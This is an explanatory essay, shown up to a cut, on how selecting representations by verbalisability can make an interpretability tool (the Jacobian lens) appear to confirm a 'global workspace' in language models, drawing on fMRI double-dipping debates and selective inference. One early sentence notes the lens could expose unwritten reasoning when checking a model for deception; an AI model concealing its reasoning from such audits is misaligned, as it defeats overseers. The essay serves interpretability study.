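# Circularity in Evaluating an Interpretability Tool on the Properties It Selects For

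## What is the problem, and where has it arisen?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model computes millions of numbers to process a single sentence, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore build tools that pick out a small part of this activity, such as the patterns that distinguish two groups of texts or the patterns that make the model more likely to produce a certain word. The property used to determine what a tool picks out is called its selection criterion.

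Once researchers have selected a set of patterns, they usually report some further property of it, the target property. Often this is a real discovery. But if the target property tends to accompany the selection criterion, any patterns chosen by that criterion would tend to have it, and the result reflects the selection at least as much as the model. An analysis is circular when its result depends on the same data, definition or instrument used to select the things under study. Circularity can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. It comes in several kinds, and it can affect one result in a paper without affecting another.

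A recent and unusually well documented case comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which picks out verbalisable representations. These are internal states that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later, whether or not it does so. The paper argues that these representations form a "global workspace", a term from theories of consciousness for a limited store whose contents are available to many processes at once, including report and reasoning.

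That is a large claim to base on a tool that selects for words. If it holds, the lens reveals reasoning that a model never writes down, which would help anyone checking a model for deception. The details of how the lens works determine how much of the evidence comes from the model and how much from the lens itself.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It does this through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position has a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention blocks add information from earlier positions, and MLP blocks (small networks that work on one position at a time) add the results of further processing.

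At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position. By the last layer, it holds the information needed for the prediction. The fixed unembedding matrix W_U then turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The value of the residual stream at an intermediate layer l is called an activation and is written h_l.

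Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Gurnee and colleagues study most, completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the natural way to reach the answer is to identify the animal first and then recall how many legs it has. One would therefore expect some trace of "spider" in the model's middle layers.

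The simplest way to look for it is the logit lens, which applies W_U to a middle-layer activation as though it had come from the last layer. But middle layers use different coordinates from the last one, and the output makes less sense the earlier the layer. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face explainer, compares the logit lens with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. Under the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

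### Building the Jacobian lens

The J-lens starts from a small disturbance. Add a tiny vector to the activation at layer l and position t, and let the model carry on. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position t. Because attention carries information forward, it also shifts the final-layer vectors at later positions t'. For a small enough disturbance the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of partial derivatives captures the relationship:

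∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t

The lens is named after this matrix, the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes as the j-th number of the activation changes. Multiplying the change in the final vector by W_U gives the change in the logits, which shows which words the disturbance makes more or less likely.

Each such matrix belongs to one prompt and one pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of them:

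J_l = average over prompts, over positions t and over positions t' ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t

Their default corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from text that resembles pretraining data. They use it to produce one square matrix per layer, though on Sonnet 4.5 they stop at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes adds noise to the readouts. The number of prompts matters little. On the team's own benchmarks, ten prompts were enough to beat the logit lens, and the other 990 brought modest gains.

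The method's central idea is averaging, which is meant to keep what the model could say because of a state and discard what it happens to be saying in one prompt. On the spider prompt, a push towards "spider" in the middle layers also pushes up "8", because the question is about legs and spiders have eight. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would mix the state's general tendency to make the model say "spider" with its particular effect in this sentence. Across a thousand unrelated texts, the link to "8" should mostly wash out, because few of them ask about legs, while the link to "spider" should remain.

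Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position do only mildly better than the logit lens in the team's benchmarks. Most of the measured advantage comes from counting effects on later words. His example is "basketball", which is an unlikely next token right after "Michael Jordan" but a plausible one a little later.

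With J_l in hand, reading an activation takes one line:

lens(h_l) = softmax( W_U norm( J_l h_l ) )

Here J_l stands in for the layers that the activation has not yet passed through, "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding, W_U converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation, on average across contexts, disposes the model to say. Replacing J_l with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens.

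A third method, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's eventual output, so the map can exploit any correlation. If one kind of middle-layer activation usually precedes a particular answer, the tuned lens will output that answer even if the activation doesn't contain it yet. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps for this reason. The Jacobian is closer to a causal measure because it depends on the effect of changing the activation rather than on what usually accompanies it.

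Every token in the vocabulary, including word fragments and punctuation marks, has a J-lens vector at layer l, which is the token's row of the matrix W_U J_l. Each vector is a direction in the residual stream. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation, so "spider" ranks high when the activation points strongly along the "spider" vector. Concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "photosynthesis", have no J-lens vector of their own.

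The lens already relies on two approximations. First, the Jacobian describes small disturbances, but the readout multiplies it by the whole activation, which is not small. Second, the lens finds the direction for a concept by averaging over ordinary text, which is a rough method. Nanda calls it crude and expects the lens to miss some concepts and flag others that are absent. He still thinks it works well enough to be useful, and the spider readouts suggest why.

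### The J-space

A model has more vocabulary tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and combinations of them may reach every point in the space. If they do, describing an activation as a combination of J-lens vectors is uninformative, because any activation could be described that way.

Gurnee and colleagues avoid this with two restrictions. A combination may use at most k J-lens vectors, for some small k, and it may add them but not subtract them. The J-space is the set of all activations that such combinations can produce. Each choice of k vectors yields a cone, the set of points reached by adding non-negative amounts of those vectors. The J-space is the union of all these cones and, despite its name, is not a vector space.

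For example, suppose a two-dimensional space has three J-lens vectors: east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and north-east (1, 1). The activation (3, 2) equals three parts east plus two parts north, but it also equals one part east plus two parts north-east, so the decomposition is not unique. If k is 2, the activation lies in the J-space. If k is 1, the J-space contains only the three rays along these vectors, and the nearest point on any of them is (2.5, 2.5). This point is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is (0.5, −0.5).

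In a real model the same split takes place in thousands of dimensions. Finding the best few vectors in the whole vocabulary is called sparse decomposition, and the team does it approximately, using gradient pursuit. It usually keeps k at or below 25, which is about how many J-lens vectors it found meaningfully active at one time, and it describes the choice as somewhat arbitrary. Some experiments use 16. As the small example shows, the choice of k affects how much of an activation is assigned to the component and how much to the remainder. With the team's settings, the J-space component accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance at any layer.

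The lens thus defines the J-space. Whether the model has a workspace of its own, and whether the J-space matches it, are separate questions, and everyone involved treats them that way. Gurnee and colleagues write that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. Nanda describes a "cognitive space" inside the model, a working memory for intermediate results, and the hope is that the J-space approximates it.

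### Changing an activation

A readout containing "spider" suggests that the model is using that concept, but the word could appear in the list even if the output depended on other parts of the computation. Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activation along it and observing the output. The J-lens vectors can be used for three such interventions.

Steering adds a multiple of a J-lens vector to the activation to strengthen the concept it represents. Ablation removes a direction from the activation to see what the model can no longer do. Ablation can target a single concept or the ten or so J-lens vectors most active at each position.

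The coordinate swap exchanges one concept for another. Because the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are not at right angles, one cannot simply read off how much of each an activation contains. The team places the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and uses its pseudoinverse V⁺ to compute the pair of coordinates c = V⁺h that best accounts for the activation in terms of those two directions. It then exchanges the two numbers, an operation written σ, and puts the result back:

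h_new = h + V( σ(c) − c )

If the activation had a "spider" coordinate of 5 and an "ant" coordinate of 1, the swap would subtract four times the "spider" vector and add four times the "ant" vector. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors does not change.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied this swap at every token position of the spider prompt, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. The prompt itself was unchanged and mentions neither animal. Swapping directions that were only a passive trace of the computation would not have changed the answer, so the later step, which goes from an animal to its number of legs, evidently took its input from the directions the lens had identified.

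The result from one prompt could be luck, so the team repeated the test on 50 prompts that also require an unspoken intermediate fact, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept ranked first in 70 per cent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### From verbalisable to global workspace

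Global workspace theory began with the psychologist Bernard Baars, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into an account of the brain. It pictures the brain as a collection of specialised processes that mostly run side by side and out of awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious, in the sense of being available for use, when it enters a small shared store from which all these processes can draw. Gurnee and colleagues take five properties from this literature and ask whether the J-space has them:

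- Report: the model can put the content into words when asked.
- Directed modulation: an instruction to hold a concept in mind brings that concept into the J-space, even while the model writes about something else.
- Internal reasoning: the contents serve as unspoken steps on the way to an answer, as "spider" does.
- Flexible generalisation: one and the same representation can feed many different operations, so that a single swap changes the answers to several different questions about a thing.
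- Selectivity: only a small part of the model's processing depends on these contents, and routine work such as producing fluent text goes on without them.

They add some structural evidence, for instance that the model's components connect unusually widely to J-lens vectors. They do not claim that a language model has the brain's architecture of separate modules and recurrent loops, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

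The order of the team's work matters here, and the team has been open about it. It searched for representations with the first property and then found, "rather surprisingly", that they had the others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the same order. The researchers started from the fact that people can often put their conscious thoughts into words, and looked for something in Claude with the same property. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, gave a matching account to two of the theory's founders. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) report that the team went looking for reportable representations and found that the rest of the network could use them too.

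In the terms introduced above, verbalisability is the selection criterion and the other four properties are target properties. Report fits awkwardly in the list because it is so close to the criterion. Gurnee and colleagues derive the lens from the effects of activations on output tokens, so they expect some relationship with verbalisation "by construction", and they present their first experiments as confirming it. *J-Space* likewise describes the link with verbal report as unsurprising on its own and identifies the discovery as the properties that come with it. Yet report appears as one of five parallels with the human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache put it first in their own list of correspondences, and in the same sentence call it "the very thing the J-space was built to capture".

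Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, hesitate to count the four properties other than report as independent discoveries. In their contribution to the same commentary, they regard the findings as significant and far from trivial, but note that a lens of this kind should be expected to pick out vectors capable of large effects inside the model. If J-lens vectors turn out to be unusually influential, the way they were selected might explain it, even if they have little else in common and exert their influence by unrelated routes.

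How much this matters depends on the claim. Nanda separates four: that models have a cognitive space for intermediate results, that the J-lens is a good way to find it, that the lens is useful in practice, and that the space is analogous to a global workspace. The lens can be useful to an auditor even if it finds exactly what its makers built it to find. But the first and last claims are about the model, so they need evidence that doesn't come from the selection. Gurnee and colleagues chose their directions by their average effect on the words the model later produces. Which of the other four properties would any directions chosen this way have had, and which could the experiments have failed to find?

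## How can selecting for one property create evidence of another?

Suppose a school district gives every student a history exam and a geography exam on the same day, and the top 1 per cent in history do far better in geography than the average student. The marks could look exactly the same whether or not people who know history also tend to know geography.

Luck might explain why the same students got high marks on both papers. Some students had slept well and others had a headache, and a good day raised both marks. The two papers might also overlap. If three of the ten questions on each are identical, a student who can answer those three does well on both. Or one teacher may have marked both papers and given extra credit for neat handwriting.

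Here the history mark is the selection criterion and knowledge of geography is the target property. Each of the three explanations describes how selecting for the first can produce evidence of the second even when nothing has been discovered. In the chance route, items are selected and tested on the same noisy data. In the definition route, the selection criterion partly implies the target property. In the shared-instrument route, one tool both selects the items and measures the outcome. A single result can involve more than one of these routes, and each needs its own remedy.

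### How large the effect can be

Put both marks on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with correlation r. Call the history mark X and the geography mark Y. Then

Y = r·X + √(1 − r²)·E

where E is everything in the geography mark that has nothing to do with the history mark. Choosing students by X tells us nothing about E, which averages zero in the chosen group. So the group's average in geography is simply r times its average in history. For students above a cutoff c, the average in history is φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of students above it. This gives

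average of Y among students with X > c = r · φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

For the top 1 per cent, c is about 2.33, φ(c) is about 0.0267 and the fraction is about 2.67. If r is 0.3, the group averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in geography. That is a big effect from a weak correlation, since the history mark accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in the geography mark. Stricter selection makes the effect bigger, although the relationship between the two marks stays the same. The top 10 per cent average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1 per cent average 1.01.

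Any of the three routes can produce the r that the formula takes as given. If either the luck of the day or handwriting accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each mark, and the rest is unrelated, r is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if three of the ten questions are shared, provided that all questions count equally and skill at one is unrelated to skill at another. Nobody could distinguish these cases from one another, or from a real link between the two subjects, using the first day's marks alone.

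They differ when the students retake geography. The table gives the average geography mark, in standard deviations, of the students who were originally in the top 1 per cent in history. Each column includes the changes made in earlier columns.

| Source of the correlation | Original marks | New sitting | Also a new marker | Also no shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on the day | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
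| Neat handwriting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared questions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Real link between the subjects | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The new sitting provides what statisticians call held-out data, which are observations that played no part in the selection. This removes the effect of luck, such as last week's headache, but handwriting and repeated questions still affect the results because they are present in both sittings.

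### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists argued publicly about the chance route in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. One image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of voxels. Researchers usually analyse only a region of interest, and they often use the same data to choose the region and to analyse it.

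Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping" and demonstrate its effect. In their first example, volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects, reveals the type of object and the type of judgement. They used all the scanning runs to pick the voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which looks careful. The classifier identified both the object category and the task more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

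The team then put random numbers through the same procedure and got equivalent results. They had selected voxels before splitting the data into training and test runs, so the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the two halves. When they selected voxels on separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real brain data, accuracy for the task also fell from above 90 per cent to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell from above 90 per cent to about 75 per cent and stayed significant. The task finding was therefore spurious, and the category finding was real but inflated.

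Strict statistics at the selection stage do not prevent this. In a second example, the team simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels tested, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The true difference between A and B was zero, but 20 of 100 simulations showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. The procedure had found the right region, but at the edges it included voxels whose noise had happened to raise their response to A.

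Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined every fMRI study published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of 134 papers, 57 (42 per cent) contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The team did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong. A paper was counted even if its main claim did not depend on the flawed analysis, and the team could not measure how large the distortions were.

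Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from results that looked too good. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at being rejected and activity in a part of the brain called the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response to angry speech. But noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate:

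observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here is roughly how closely repeated measurements agree. The team put it at about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, so even a perfect underlying relationship should produce an observed correlation of just under 0.75.

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" examined 55 articles containing 274 significant correlations between brain activity and individual traits. Researchers from 53 of the articles replied to an email asking how they had chosen their voxels. In 28 of the articles, they had selected voxels because the activity correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these articles.

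The team also showed that selection can produce strong correlations from pure noise. It simulated 1,000 experiments, each with ten people and 10,000 voxels of random numbers, and kept the voxels that passed a significance threshold. Their average activity correlated very strongly with an equally random trait, and the scatterplots looked convincing. The paper also gives a financial example, in which temperatures on Adak Island in Alaska had a correlation of −0.87 over ten trading days with a set of New York stocks that the team had picked from 3,315 candidates.

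A comparison group doesn't protect against selection applied to only one of the groups. One of the surveyed studies reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the voxel where the correlation was strongest in men, which inflated the men's figure but not the women's. Even random data could therefore have produced the apparent sex difference.

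*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues, defends the usual method as a valid one-step search for regions that correlate with a trait. It also objects that the survey asked how researchers plotted their data, which reveals little about how they made their inferences. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) describes the argument as overstated and its core as already familiar to people in the field.

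The defenders are right that if researchers test every voxel once and correct properly for the number of tests, a voxel that passes is good evidence that some correlation exists. Vul and colleagues grant this in principle, though they doubt that all the studies made the correction properly. But this defence does not show that the reported size of the correlation is accurate, and a reader who sees 0.88 will take it as the actual size.

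Double dipping can happen without thousands of candidates. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in the firing of some neurons after an intervention, then sort the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The least active neurons now appear to fire more after the intervention. But some of them were less active only by chance at the first measurement, and would have looked more active at the second even without the intervention.

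### Splitting the data, or correcting for the selection

The simplest remedy is to divide the data, select on one part and test on the other. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest splitting the data into odd and even scanning runs. Researchers can explore the first part freely, as long as they do not explore it again after seeing the second. They can also swap the parts and combine the results, a method called cross-validation, but they must repeat the selection for each split. The mistake with the classifier in the first example was to select only once, using all the data.

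Another option is a criterion that noise in the result cannot influence, such as the anatomical boundary of a brain region. It is easy to choose a criterion that only seems to meet this condition. Suppose researchers select voxels by their total response to A and B, and then test the difference between A and B. If the experiment included fewer trials of B, this selection biases the difference towards B, even though the sum and the difference seem unrelated. The estimate for B is noisier, so voxels where it is high by chance are more likely to be selected.

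When the data cannot be split, selective inference methods can account for selection in the calculation itself. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews these methods. In the review's simplest case, researchers measure many candidates once each, with normally distributed noise, and estimate the true value of the one that scored highest. The usual 90 per cent confidence interval should contain that value nine times in ten. In simulations, it did so less than 1 per cent of the time when no candidate had a real advantage, 78 per cent of the time with a medium signal, and 89 per cent with a strong one.

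The correction accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. It treats the winner's score as a draw from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. Suppose the winner scored 3.0, with a noise level of 1, and the runner-up scored 2.9. A candidate with a true value of zero will rarely score above 2.9, but when it does, it reaches 3.0 about 72 per cent of the time, so the winning score is very weak evidence that the true value is above zero. If the runner-up scored only 0.5, a candidate with a true value of zero that beat it would reach 3.0 less than half a per cent of the time, and the winning score is nearly as strong evidence as it would be without selection.

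This explains why a strong signal needs almost no correction. When one candidate is far ahead, noise is unlikely to change which one wins. In close contests, the corrected interval can become too wide to be useful. The method also requires an exact statement of how the selection was made, which researchers can't give if they chose by looking through plots. Sample splitting can handle such informal selection, but it fails when each candidate has only one measurement, because the held-out part contains no data on the winner. Neufeld and colleagues describe a solution called data thinning, which adds artificial noise to turn one measurement into two independent ones, each carrying part of the information.

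Interpretability researchers have begun to use these methods. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) applies selective inference to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network's output. Selective inference suits this task because the highlighted parts were chosen for their high scores.

### What fresh data leave in place

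These remedies address circularity that arises by chance, but not circularity that arises because the criterion and the target overlap by definition. *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026), a paper on predicting traits from maps of brain connections, illustrates this limit. It defines the contribution of double dipping as the prediction error when the same sample is used for both selection and prediction, minus the error when an independent sample is used for selection. This is the right way to measure the chance route, because subtracting cancels whatever the two set-ups share and leaves only the effect of reusing noise. But if the criterion and the target overlap by definition, that overlap is present in both set-ups and cancels too. A difference of zero would therefore show that chance contributed nothing, but the result could still be circular.

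The clearest cases of the definition route come from machine learning. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease whenever a certain blood value passes a threshold, and someone trains a model to predict the diagnosis from records that include the blood value. The model will be nearly perfect, even on new patients. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) calls such inputs circular features and distinguishes them from accidental leaks. In one leak it mentions, patient ID numbers predicted the diagnosis because the data came from several institutions that had supplied different proportions of sick patients. Testing on data from a new hospital would reveal the problem with the ID numbers but not the one with the blood value, because the blood value's link to the diagnosis is genuine. The model still hasn't learned anything about the disease, only how the diagnosis is defined.

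In research the overlap is seldom so complete, and it can go unnoticed through several steps of reasoning. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that analyses presenting existing knowledge as new discovery affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade. If an established fact already implies a pattern, finding the pattern only rediscovers the fact, no matter how many brains are scanned. Rubinov recommends building the established facts into a benchmark model and counting as a discovery only what the model fails to reproduce.

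Fresh data also fails to remove the circularity that comes from selecting and testing with the same instrument, because the instrument's quirks affect each new sample. The Jacobian lens can have this problem wherever it is used both to define the J-space and to check whether a concept has entered it. Chance is a smaller worry there, because the team runs its experiments on prompts it did not use to build the lens.

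*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes much the same distinction for interpretability as a whole, separating estimation error from a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim about it. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had not corrected for the number of voxels tested, and a standard correction removes the effect. The paper classes this kind of problem as estimation error.

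The paper's own demonstration feeds 300 film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, mostly because no one had corrected for multiple tests. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance under cross-validation, because even a random network passes on some information about its input words. The held-out reviews confirmed that a probe could recover sentiment from the activations, but not that the network had computed it.

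So held-out data fix only the problem that arises by chance. The other two require a different measure of the target or a different tool, and collecting more data with the same measure and tool will not fix them.

### Could the result have failed?

Every study selects something, and a criterion can lead to a real discovery, so selection is not wrong in itself. Philosophers have long argued about when evidence counts less because a hypothesis was made to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to accommodate it. A strict version of this view would rule out using the same data both to arrive at a claim and to support it.

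The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo points out that this is too strict. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. The claim that the table is 120 centimetres long comes from the reading, and the reading is also the evidence for it. No one objects to this, or to using a DNA match both to pick out a suspect and as evidence against them. But it is objectionable for researchers to search through many factors and report only the impressive correlations. All of these cases use the data twice, but they differ in how easily the data could have seemed to support a false claim.

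Mayo turns this into a requirement called severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that a claim built from the data is bound to fit, so either every double use of data fails the requirement or the double use makes no difference. Mayo answers that what matters is how often the procedure yields a *wrong* claim, which can be rare even if the procedure always yields some claim. For example, a ruler always gives a length, but it rarely measures a 150-centimetre table as 120 centimetres.

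Whether a result that follows a selection supports a claim depends on what the result would have been if the claim were false. For example, the claim might be that students who know history also tend to know geography. If the two exams share three questions, the top history students would average 0.8 in geography even if the claim were false, so the observed 0.8 is no evidence for it. If the district selects the students in exactly the same way but the geography exam is on another day, with different questions and a different marker, they would average near zero if the claim were false, so 0.8 is strong evidence.

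An overlap also doesn't necessarily invalidate a whole result. If the exam papers share three questions and the top history students average 1.4, the overlap explains 0.8 of that and something else must explain the other 0.6. The right baseline is what the selection would produce by itself, which may be far from zero. Rubinov's benchmark models are an attempt to supply that figure. One can calculate it in the exam example, but has to estimate it for most research tools.

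A result supports a claim only if the claim being false would have made a negative result likely. The possibility of a negative result for some other reason, such as a broken scanner or a sample too small to show anything, isn't enough, because such a result wouldn't tell us whether the claim is true. Kriegeskorte and colleagues' first procedure fails this requirement, since it found object categories and tasks in random numbers.

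Some statisticians reject severity as a measure of evidence. Mayo (2025) replies to critics who appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so results the test could have produced but didn't are irrelevant. This unresolved dispute matters for the chance route, where the two sides disagree about whether a long search weakens the resulting finding. It matters much less for definitions and instruments. If shared questions make an average of 0.8 equally probable whether the claim is true or false, then 0.8 is no evidence under the likelihood principle too.

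Researchers often judge whether a result could have failed by how much it surprised them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues express surprise at the other four properties. This is a reason to take the finding seriously, because people who know a model well have some idea of what to expect from it. But surprise depends on what the researchers had already worked out about their tool, and people can be surprised by the consequences of a definition they wrote.

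## Which results follow from how the tool is built?

A single formula defines the J-lens, so we can derive what its vectors would do in any network and compare that with what Gurnee and colleagues observed.

### Pushing along a J-lens vector

Write w_x for the row of W_U that gives token x its score. The J-lens vector for x at layer l is then

v_x = J_lᵀ w_x

where ᵀ marks the transpose, which takes a direction in the output back to a direction in the activation. Now add a small multiple a of this vector to an activation. Averaged over the prompts and positions that went into the lens, the final-layer vector changes by J_l(a·v_x), and the score of x changes by

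w_x · J_l(a·v_x) = a·|v_x|²

A token's J-lens vector, v_x, is the gradient of that token's average score. A push along v_x therefore raises the score on average, in proportion to the vector's squared length, and no other push of the same size raises it more.

This calculation ignores the rescaling before unembedding and, on Sonnet 4.5, the last layer, which the team's lens skips. Otherwise it uses only the definition, so it would hold even in a network with random weights.

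The same reasoning covers the coordinate swap. If an activation has coordinates c_s and c_t along the source and target vectors, the swap adds (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s) to it. On average, the target's score then rises relative to the source's by

(c_s − c_t)·|v_t − v_s|²

which is positive whenever the source had the larger coordinate. Suppose the coordinates are 4 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", and the two vectors have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5. The squared distance between them is 1, so the gap between the scores shifts by 3, and the odds of "rugby" against "soccer" rise about twentyfold.

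### Naming a sport and reporting a thought

One of the team's experiments is very close to this calculation. Sonnet 4.5 has to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it in one word. At the colon before the answer, "Soccer" ranks high in the J-lens, and the model answers "Soccer". When the team swaps the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token position, the model answers "Rugby".

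The team repeated this across 14 categories with random targets, excluding any already among the model's ten most likely outputs. In a version that scaled every change to the same strength, the target reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

The direction of this effect is not evidence for a workspace, because a small enough swap should, on average, produce an effect in the same direction in any network. The team also found that the J-lens ranks candidate answers in much the same order as the model's output does, especially in later layers. This also follows largely from how the lens is built, because J_l approaches the identity matrix towards the end of the network, and reading the lens becomes almost the same operation as computing the output.

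The size of the effect has to be measured, because a swap is a large change and the nonlinear layers in between could dampen or distort it. The average can also hide disagreement between prompts. If a push raises a word's score by 10 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.5 in nine others, the average effect is positive even though the word usually becomes less likely. When Nanda and two colleagues repeated the verbal-report experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, they found only a "weak but positive" effect.

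In another experiment, the team tested words that the model was not about to say. They told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they began its reply with a claim that it had detected something, the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens also showed "elephant" earlier, at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. This suggested that the model draws on its activations at those earlier positions when it answers.

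The team therefore added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the activations on the user's message. In most trials, the model named the injected word when it said what it had detected. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply.

The lens averages over effects on all later positions, so a push on the user's message should make "lightning" more likely somewhere in what follows, but the formula does not determine where. It is therefore a finding that the word appeared only when the prompt called for a report. The team takes this as a sign that the vectors represent something the model *can* say, rather than a tendency to say it.

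But a push of equal strength everywhere could produce much the same result. Suppose "lightning" has a chance of 1 in 1,000 where the model names its thought and 1 in 10 million elsewhere in the reply. A push that multiplies the word's odds by 5,000 raises the first chance to 83 per cent and the second to only 1 in 2,000. The team tracked the word's reciprocal rank, which depends on how likely the word was before the push. Comparing the change in the word's score at each position would show whether the push is stronger when the model is asked for a report.

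Even the success of the injection isn't guaranteed. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the method to two models that pass activations through the same layers several times. One of them, Huginn, put content it had computed itself into words 98 per cent of the time, but never reported an injected concept in 97 attempts. The other, Ouro, did report injected concepts. Unlike Huginn, it had been trained to produce readable output after every pass. Huginn's result is a little less surprising because many of its lens vectors point to the state at the end of a pass, not the final output, so the calculation above applies to them only indirectly.

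### Effects on other words

A push along the vector for x changes the score of another token y by a(v_x · v_y) on average. So if the vectors for "ant" and "6" have a positive dot product, a push towards "ant" also raises the score of "6". This could explain why the answer to the spider prompt changed, even if no later step looks up how many legs an animal has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some "6", the two swaps should start to work at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, at the median. The formula doesn't predict this order, but one would expect it if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

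The results on flexible generalisation follow less directly from the formula. The team took prompts about different aspects of the same concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each. A lens vector for "China" should make the word "China" more likely, but its definition doesn't require it to produce "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" for the corresponding prompts.

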